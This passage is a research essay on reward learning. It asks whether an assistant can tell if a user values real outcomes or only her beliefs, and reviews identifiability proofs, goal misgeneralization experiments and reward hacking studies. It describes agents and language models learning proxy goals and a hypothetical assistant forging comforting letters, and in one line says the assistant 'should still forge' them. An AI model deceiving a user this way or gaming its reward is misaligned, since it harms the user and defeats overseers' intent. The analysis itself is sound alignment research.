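Both of Ana's possible rewards explain her behaviour if we assume she is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what a learner can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her biases. Her policy, which is what she does in every situation, is $\pi = p(R)$. They suppose the learner knows the whole policy and has to work out the reward and the planner.

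Any reward can fit any policy if we choose a suitable planner. The table gives five explanations of why Ana buys medicine and refuses forged letters. The first four follow Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions, and the fifth adapts the idea to outcomes and experiences.

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Her brother to be well | She picks the better option |
| Her brother to be ill | She picks the worse option every time |
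| Nothing | She does what she does, whatever her reward |
| To perform, at each moment, exactly the action that she performs | She picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To believe that her brother is well | She picks the better option, but overlooks the fact that a forgery would fool her |

Observing people in new environments doesn't help here, because all five explanations predict the same choices in every environment. It did help Amin and Singh's experimenter, whose subject always chose optimally.

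We might hope that Occam's razor would at least eliminate the silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. Let $K$ be the length of the shortest program that produces something. Running a planner on a reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair is nearly a program for the policy:

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1$$

Let $p_\pi$ be the planner in the third row, which produces $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. Given the policy, it takes only a few lines to construct $p_\pi$ and pair it with a reward of zero:

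$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

So no explanation of Ana's behaviour can be much shorter than the one in which she wants nothing. The second row puts a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, so it is about as long as the first row but has the opposite reward.

The proof requires a language in which these steps are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is just "0", and that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. They also conjecture that the explanations most people would accept are considerably longer than the silly ones. In one study they cite, people paid more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to specify how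 much of each payment was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

This conjecture seems plausible, but the problem doesn't depend on it. If the sensible explanation and its opposite are equally short, an assistant can't use simplicity to decide whether to cure Ana's brother or make him worse. The explanation in the fifth row is also only slightly longer than a sensible account of someone who wants beliefs, since it adds a single oversight. Even if Ana refused a thousand forged letters, a learner could attribute every refusal to that oversight.

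To make progress, the learner needs assumptions that observation alone can't supply, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They reason that people must share some, because we routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and our judgements often agree.

An assistant might assume, for example, that people usually pick the better option when they understand their options. This rules out the second, third and fifth rows, so refusing a forged letter can count as evidence for the outcome-based reward. It doesn't rule out the fourth, in which Ana is perfectly rational and cares only about her own actions. Also assuming that people care about results would rule out that row, but this assumption can't be strictly true if some people pay for the warm glow of giving.

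Neither assumption helps an assistant that has seen only everyday purchases, because Ana makes no mistakes under either reward and both rewards concern results. The assistant would need an assumption about the rewards themselves. It could assume that people generally want the things they think about when they plan, though this is a factual claim that might be false. Alternatively, its designers could decide that deceiving someone without her consent is a serious harm unless there is strong evidence that she would welcome it. This is a judgement about which error is worse, and it raises the harm assigned to deception in the threshold.

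### What evolution would have favoured

Perhaps facts about where human motives come from can justify a prior, as Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson proposed in *Unto Others* (1998). Brunero's *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* (2002) reports that they thought experiments on helping couldn't settle the matter because one can always invent an internal psychological reward to explain why someone helped. They turned to natural selection instead. According to the London Review of Books' review of the book, they concluded that selection would favour desires for other people's welfare that don't depend on getting a favour back or on a "warm feeling".

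Their strongest argument is about reliability. A parent who wants their child to be safe has to notice when the child is in danger and act. A parent who wants only to avoid distress has to notice the danger, become distressed, and realise that helping is the best way to feel better. If each step before acting works nine times in ten, and acting never fails, the first parent helps 90 per cent of the time and the second 73 per cent. The second parent may also find an easier way to feel better, such as a drink or a walk. Children of the first kind of parent would survive more often, so selection should favour direct concern for children, with or without a dislike of distress.

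Stich (2007), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, finds none of Sober and Wilson's arguments convincing, though he thinks the most powerful one raises deep issues about how the mind produces action. As Schulz (2011) summarises his objections in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, Stich holds that three of the four arguments fail on their own terms, and that the fourth overlooks findings in cognitive science that give egoists several replies.

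One such reply uses sub-doxastic states, which are pieces of information that guide a person's thinking without being ordinary beliefs that she can inspect and revise. If a parent has to learn from experience that helping her child relieves her distress, she may learn instead that drinking relieves it. But evolution could have built in the information that only helping relieves it, in a form that experience can't change. A parent who wanted only to feel better would then help her child almost as reliably as one who cared about the child directly. The reliability argument still works if such a mechanism would have been harder to evolve than direct concern, but that is difficult to know.

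The argument is even weaker against a reward on beliefs. A parent who wants to believe that her child is safe doesn't need to become distressed before she acts. As long as she doesn't foresee being deceived, she acts exactly as if she wanted the child to be safe. Selection can favour one motive over the other only if they lead to different behaviour, just as Ana's assistant can tell her motives apart only if they lead to different purchases. The two motives would rarely have led ancestral parents to behave differently, since few can have had the opportunity to arrange convincing false news about their children and then forget having done it.

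Evolution also leaves people with motives that suited past conditions. In the interview, Cohen points out that sperm banks are too recent to have affected how people evolved to behave. Convincing forgeries are similarly recent. So even if we correctly worked out how people evolved to respond to a crying child, we might not know how they would respond to a perfect imitation of a happy one.

Even if Sober and Wilson are right that purely egoistic motives are unlikely, this means only that the weight on outcomes, $w$, is above zero. With a mixed reward, the medicine is worth 30 and the forgery $45.7(1-w)$, so the assistant should still forge unless $w$ is at least 0.344. Their argument gives no estimate of $w$. It is also mainly about parents and children, and would need to be extended to brothers, and then further to strangers. Stich later argued in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation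 for psychological altruism* (2016) that even if some people are altruists, there may be no purely evolutionary explanation for their altruism.

### What the brain rewards and what people want

A more direct approach would be to look at how the brain produces desires. The brain has a reward system that trains desires, but the signal that trains a desire need not be what the desire is about. The existence of this system therefore doesn't show that people ultimately seek its activity, which would make their rewards experience-based or close to it.

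Byrnes (2021), in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, explains the difference by imagining an agent that starts with a model of the world and no desires. A demon watches the reward signal and edits the agent's desires to match it. If the agent expected to like something and the reward was low, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable. The demon knows nothing about the world and follows simple rules of thumb. Byrnes thinks people work roughly like this, with the brainstem and hypothalamus in the demon's role. The desires are attached to concepts in the agent's model, so they can be about food, friends or a brother's health, even though a signal inside the head produced them.

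The agent can also come to desire the reward signal itself, which is known as wireheading. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, where the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong drive, where it wants nothing else. He suggests that nearly everyone has at most the weak drive, since people like to feel good but also care about other things.

Byrnes gives two reasons why desires might attach to things in the world. First, credit may go mainly to whatever the agent was thinking about just before the reward arrived, so the reward itself comes too late to get much of the credit. Second, once one concept predicts a reward accurately, there is no error left to correct, so a concept that arrives later gets no credit. For example, a child learns that candy is good and finds out years later that certain signals in her brain accompany eating it, but this discovery doesn't make her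 want the signals. Byrnes calls this effect "finders keepers", and it resembles what psychologists call blocking.

Suppose that, in Ana's case, the desirability of a situation is the sum of the weights on the concepts it involves, and each reward moves every active concept's weight by a tenth of the prediction error. Her brother's being well brings a reward of 100. If she starts with only the concept "he is well", its weight rises to 100. When she later forms the concept "I feel relieved", the error is zero, so the new concept's weight stays at zero. If she has both concepts from the start, their weights rise together to 50 each. If the second appears when the first has reached 50, they end at 75 and 25. The weight on outcomes is therefore 1, 0.5 and 0.75 in the three histories, and in each the forgery is worth less than the medicine.

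This supports the outcome-based reward only if Ana learned to think about her brother before she learned to think about her own relief. That seems likely, but Byrnes also mentions that the brain may be biased towards giving credit to simple functions of what a person senses rather than to abstract ideas. He says he is confused about how this works. His account of the brain is deliberately simplified, so it gives us a reason to adjust the prior but does not measure anyone's desires.

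The picture also shows how two rewards can coexist in one person. If someone fools Ana with a forged letter, her reward system responds to the good news as it would to an honest letter. But when she considers a forgery in advance, she imagines her brother being ill, and her desire for him to be well makes the plan unattractive. *Reward Function Design* describes the same gap in artificial agents, where complex plans usually depend on a learned estimate of value rather than the true reward. Training brings the estimate close to the true reward in familiar situations, but the two differ in unfamiliar ones. An assistant would forge the letter if it took the brain's signal to be Ana's reward, and send the medicine if it took her desires to be her reward. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a reward function to explain choices, so her desires are the better candidate for that function.

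De Font-Reaulx draws a similar distinction in the language of psychology. On the account he considers orthodox, people have a basic capacity to evaluate experiences as good or bad, which corresponds to reward. They calculate the value of an outcome from the effects they expect it to have. He argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers these calculated values and not the reward that helped to produce them. For example, if Miriam gets a flu vaccination, the method might assign reward to being vaccinated, when she values it only because she doesn't want the flu.

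He proposes representing the reasons for a value as well as its size. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value $r(o)$ plus the difference it makes to other things that the person values:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

For Ana's medicine, which raises her brother's chance of being well from 0.4 to 0.7, the impact is $0.3 \times 100 = 30$. In the formula, his health may have an intrinsic value of 100, or it may have no intrinsic value and get its 100 from its effect on Ana's belief, provided that the letters are always right. Once the letters are forged, his health no longer affects her belief, so in the second case its value falls to zero. The formula defines precisely what the assistant needs to know, but Ana's everyday choices are consistent with both cases.

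De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume on a man who exercises to stay healthy. Asked why he wants to be healthy, the man says that sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. We could question Ana in the same way. She might say that she wants her brother to be well, but be unable to explain why. Or she might say that she couldn't bear to lose him, which could mean that she wants to avoid grief or just that he matters a lot to her. Her answers would be some evidence, but with the same weaknesses as her answers about hypothetical machines.

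The proposal is more useful for extending what a learner already knows. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because he can infer this from other things that people value. Similarly, if Ana has turned down comforting lies about her marriage and her work, her assistant could reasonably infer that she wouldn't want one about her brother either. The assistant would need a few separating choices to start from, but it wouldn't have to test her about everyone she loves. The inference might still be wrong, since people can care about the truth in one part of life and not in another.

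## Which of the two would a trained reward model learn?

Developers rarely write down a prior for an assistant. They usually train a reward model, whose inductive bias acts as a prior. That bias comes from the network's architecture, its earlier training, the training procedure and the form of the data. When Ana's comparisons fit a reward for her brother's health and a reward for her believing he is healthy equally well, the bias determines which of the two the model learns.

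### Reward and value

People make choices partly because of what they expect to happen later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste, her assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

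The reward of a state is what the person gets from being in it. Its value adds what she can expect afterwards, if all later actions are the best ones:

$$V(s) = r(s) - r_* + \mathrm{E}[V(s')]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $r_*$ is the highest average reward per step that any policy achieves. Subtracting $r_*$ keeps the total from growing without limit. If Alice eats vegetables for her health, they have a low reward and a high value.

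Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states to show how much harm confusing the two does. In the common state, where the reward is 0, an agent can try to reach an instrumental goal, where the reward is −1, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the instrumental goal, it can stay or move to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward $M$ and then returns to the common state. A longer version of the paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), gives the best average reward per step as $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 200$, this average is 1.95, and the states compare as follows.

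| State | Reward | Value, relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 195 |
| Terminal goal | 200 | 198 |

Suppose a reward model is right about everything except the instrumental goal, to which it assigns 2 instead of −1. Under this model, an agent that always moves on collects an average of 1.98 per step, because it spends most of its time waiting in the common state. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal collects 2 on every step. The trained agent therefore stops there, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst possible result in this world. An error of 3 units is enough to cause this, even though the prize is worth 200. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of value into the reward, however small, has the same effect once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough.

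Standard preference learning can produce exactly this mixture. It assumes that a person compares two clips by adding up the rewards inside them. Marklund and colleagues assume instead that she also counts what she expects to follow the last state, which they call a plausible model and which most people would recognise in themselves. Take the shortest possible clips, two single transitions from the same starting state to $s_1$ and to $s_1'$. She picks the transition to $s_1$ with probability

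$$\sigma\big(V(s_1) - V(s_1')\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the softmax formula for two options with $\beta = 1$. The learner believes that the same probability is $\sigma(\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1'))$, where $\hat r$ is the reward it is estimating. With unlimited data, it can match her choices only if every difference in $\hat r$ equals the corresponding difference in $V$. If a chain of comparisons connects all the states, $\hat r$ is therefore the value function plus a constant. In the three-state world, such a reward model scores the instrumental goal almost as highly as the terminal one.

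With longer clips, some of the expected rewards arrive within the clip, and the learner recovers a blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues see signs of this blend in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed at the top rung. This is one game, and Marklund and colleagues don't expect real reward models to be the exact mixtures of reward and value that their theorem requires.

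### Letters as signs, health as a means

Marklund and colleagues write about means and ends, not about experiences and outcomes, so applying their theorem to Ana is an inference. It seems to apply whether she values outcomes as a means to experiences or the reverse.

Suppose she wants her brother to be well, and she compares short records that each end with the arrival of a letter. With the earlier numbers, where his recovery is worth 100, she values a good letter 78.8 more than a bad one, but only as a sign of his health. A learner that treats value as reward instead gives the letter a reward of its own.

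Now suppose she wants only to believe that he is well, and she compares descriptions of what might happen to him next, each ending before a letter arrives. If he is well, the letter will probably bring good news, and her later belief that he is well will average 0.778. If he is ill, it will average 0.148. She therefore values the description in which he is well 63 more than the one in which he is ill, and the reward model learns to reward his health itself, though she wanted it only as a means to good news.

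So the point at which the records stop may determine what the network rewards, whatever Ana wants.

The two mistakes aren't equally dangerous. According to Marklund and colleagues, treating means as ends does the most harm when the real goal is hard to reach repeatedly and the means is easy to repeat. A brother recovers from an illness once, but a system could forge a letter from him every morning, so a system rewarded for letters might keep forging them instead of curing him. A system that wrongly valued his health would cure him and make no effort to get his letter to her, but the letter would usually reach her anyway.

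*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a model of choice that includes the value a person anticipates at the end of each clip, and shows that a learner using this model can infer her goals whatever her beliefs are. In principle, this would stop a reward model from treating a letter as a goal in itself because it was a good sign. It wouldn't help if Ana's brother recovered and she came to believe it at the same step in every clip, since the reward could then be for either the recovery or her belief.

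In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) raises a problem that comes before this one. A person may attach rewards to states in her own mental picture of the world, which she updates in her own way. The learner then has to discover both what those states are and how much each is worth. For example, it would have to discover whether Ana attaches reward to the condition of her brother's lungs or to her own confidence about them.

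### A hundred choices in a million

Even if the data do contain separating choices, a network may make little use of them. Training usually minimises an average loss, the mean of $-\ln p$ over all the choices, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to what the person chose. Suppose the data contain a million of Ana's choices, and 100 of them separate the two rewards by 0.37 nats each, as in the earlier example. An ideal Bayesian adds up the evidence and gains 37 nats, which multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by about $10^{16}$. The average loss falls by only

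$$\frac{100 \times 0.37}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.000037 \text{ nats per choice}$$

Developers would probably not notice the difference. With the probabilities from that example, 0.9 and 0.5, the true hypothesis would predict about 90 of the 100 separating choices correctly, and the false one about 50. Their accuracies over all million choices would therefore differ by 0.004 percentage points. A random test set of 10,000 choices would contain one separating choice on average, and more than a third of such sets would contain none.

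The sum and the average hold the same information, and a network that had fitted everything else perfectly would still gain by getting the hundred separating choices right. But real models don't fit that well. Suppose the records of Ana's letters are complete and those of her brother's health are patchy. A model that uses the letters might then give her ordinary choices an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.7001, while a model that uses his health gives them 0.7. Over a million choices, that difference adds up to 143 nats, nearly four times the evidence from the separating choices. A Bayesian who compared only these two models would also pick the wrong one.

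Steinhardt and Evans describe the same danger in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with misspecified models. In their example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A system that models her plan could be right every time, but small errors in its model could bring it below 99 per cent. If a short cut to the goal then appeared, the first system would predict that she would carry on with the boring task.

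They consider the objection that a system with the right explanation should also predict details better, such as how Ana goes about the work. They call this reasonable but cite a precedent from linguistics. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet for a long time the models that best predicted the next word did not use it, because it improved predictions only in uncommon cases. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and concentrating on getting those right. For Ana, this would mean giving extra weight to the hundred choices that separate the two explanations, and somebody would have to know which choices those are.

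### Coins, cheese and spoons

Experiments on simple agents have shown what networks learn when two features coincide in training but not afterwards. In the best-known experiment, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

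A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how completely an agent can ignore the intended goal. Its agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, and it may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

It is hard to predict which feature a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, so its choice usually matched the original goal's colour rather than its shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents and found that shape usually influenced their later choices more than colour did. Parts of the same network can also learn different goals. The CoinRun agent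 had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated the reward to come. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 trials.

They also trained an agent that came close to confusing means with ends. It earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it went out of its way to collect them all, including those it had no use for.

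In these experiments, a modest number of separating cases corrected much of the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Much rarer cases may have no effect. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a result that resembles the average-loss calculation. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If separating situations make up at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can meet that standard. The theorem shows only that training can produce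 such a policy, but in their experiments standard training did teach the wrong goal. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes and varied the share of separating mazes from 0.001 to 10 per cent. The mouse learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent in two of the three tasks and about 1 per cent in the other. Ana's hundred choices in a million are 0.01 per cent, well below both thresholds.

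Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let an adversary choose the training mazes by searching for those where the agent's score fell furthest below the best possible. The adversary usually found the separating mazes and repeated them, because an agent with the wrong goal does badly there. The strongest version worked at every share above zero that they tried, though it was given the best possible score for each maze. The method also needs a reliable reward in the separating cases. The experimenters could provide one because they knew that the mouse should go for the cheese, but nobody knows what score to give a forged letter until Ana has said whether she wants it.

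All these agents received the correct reward and learned the wrong goal from it. A reward model also has to learn the reward itself, and *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* tested this step in three simulated robot tasks. The experiments described earlier hid features from the learner, but the paper also tested more favourable conditions, with 52,326 comparisons and every relevant feature visible.

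| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Robot's success, learned reward | Robot's success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it nearer the mouth also meant moving it further back. The reward model learned to reward moving it further back, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Test accuracy was high despite this error, because the test comparisons came from the same sort of movements as the training ones. With noisy preferences, some models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent. A simulated expert supplied the preferences, so quirks of human judgement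 did not cause the failures.

### Do larger models make the same mistakes?

In recent experiments, large language models also picked up features that merely coincided with the right answer, even though they contain much more knowledge about the world than the small networks used in the maze and robot-arm experiments.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment closely related to CoinRun. It trained language models on multiple-choice questions where the right answer was always A. The reward was correct for every training question, but the models came to pursue the answer's position, and their behaviour also changed on kinds of data they had not trained on.

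*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined three Tülu 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, that share the same supervised fine-tuning data. That data contained accidental patterns. For example, answers in Malay and Indonesian were often short, so the models learned to be brief in those languages. All three models learned such patterns to a significant degree. The smallest followed them most consistently, but size did not make a very large difference.

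These results give us less reason to expect that scale alone would lead a reward model to the right hypothesis about Ana, but they don't show that it would choose the wrong one. The order of the letters A to D has no bearing on whether an answer is true, whereas a brother's health and his sister's belief in it are both things a person might sensibly want.

### Screens or facts

A reward model can use only what it can infer from its records. Steinhardt and Evans note that websites can store the pixels a user saw and every click she made, which gives inverse reinforcement learning plenty of data about what users do on screen but very little about the rest of their lives. A log might show that a student read course notes on most days of the term, but not that she passed the exam or that passing led to a job.

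In Ana's case, the log would contain her payments, the messages she opened and perhaps the thumbs-up she gave to good news. Its only information about her brother's lungs would be what someone wrote about them. A network might still infer his health from the messages, as Ana does, but it would have to construct that variable itself, whereas the cheerful message is already in the data. The likely error is that it would reward how things look, as evaluators do when they see only part of a situation.

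Unlike logs of screens, written descriptions can include a fact that nobody in the story knows, such as that a man died in March while his sister went on receiving letters in his name. A person who reads two such stories and says which she would prefer to happen is making a choice that separates valuing experiences from valuing outcomes, though a hypothetical one. Anyone who trains a reward model on written comparisons can therefore include as many of these cases as they like. Ordinary chat logs, where the user rates an answer that she can't check, would contain hardly any.

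### What pretraining brings in

Today's reward models usually start from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, which changes their inductive bias. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that pretrained networks can have entirely different biases from networks trained from scratch. The agents in the mazes may therefore be a poor guide to today's reward models.

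The effect occurs with values as well as grammar. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) used different reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible reply to a prompt, then compared the words each model ranked highest and lowest. Reward models built on Meta's Llama language models differed systematically from those built on Google's Gemma. The underlying language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to words. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data. So two developers could train reward models on the same comparisons from Ana, starting from different base models, and get different accounts of what she values.

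Pretraining may also affect which features a network can easily use. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found that, in all 11 models tested, fine-tuning generalised better when it built on relations whose answers were linearly readable in the pretrained model, meaning that a simple weighted sum of the network's internal activity could recover them. The fine-tuned models' wrong answers also tended to follow this earlier structure. These relations were factual, but if the same holds for rewards, a reward model would generalise from Ana's comparisons using whichever was easier to read from the pretrained model, the fact that her brother is well or the fact that she thinks so.

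There is some reason to expect this to favour outcomes. People write a great deal about betrayal, false friends and comforting lies, mostly as though the truth mattered to them. A model trained on their words probably has separate representations of what is true and what somebody believes, since it would struggle to follow a detective story without them. It has probably also absorbed the common opinion that sending someone a forged letter from a dying brother would be cruel. These resemble the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought a learner would need, except that nobody chose them.

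It is weak evidence about Ana, though. What people write about truth has the same faults as their answers about experience machines, and some of it reflects how they would like to seem. They also write in favour of white lies and of sparing the dying bad news. Later training can change the balance too. In experiments with coloured shapes in a maze, Brown and Young found that goals learned early persisted through a second stage of training on a different goal, but also that repeating a feature in both stages strengthened its influence and left the new features with less. It is a long extrapolation, but if chat users mostly reward pleasant news, preference training might strengthen any tendency to favour pleasant news that the model already had.

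The experiments described here set colour against shape, position against content, or a spoon's direction against its distance from a mouth. None sets a fact against a person's belief in it, so none tests the pair of hypotheses about Ana.

Such a test looks feasible. Researchers could write many pairs of short stories in which every letter is honest, and label the better story in each pair by whether the brother is well. Labelling by whether his sister believes he is well would give the same labels, so the data would favour neither rule. The researchers could then train reward models on these pairs and test them on stories with forged or lost letters. Whether the models scored the forged-letter or lost-letter stories higher would show their inductive bias, but not what any real person wants. Repeating the test with several base models, and with stories that stop before or after the letter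 arrives, would show how much the result depends on pretraining and on the form of the data. Adding stories on which the two rules disagree, from one in ten thousand up to one in ten, would show how many it takes to change the result.
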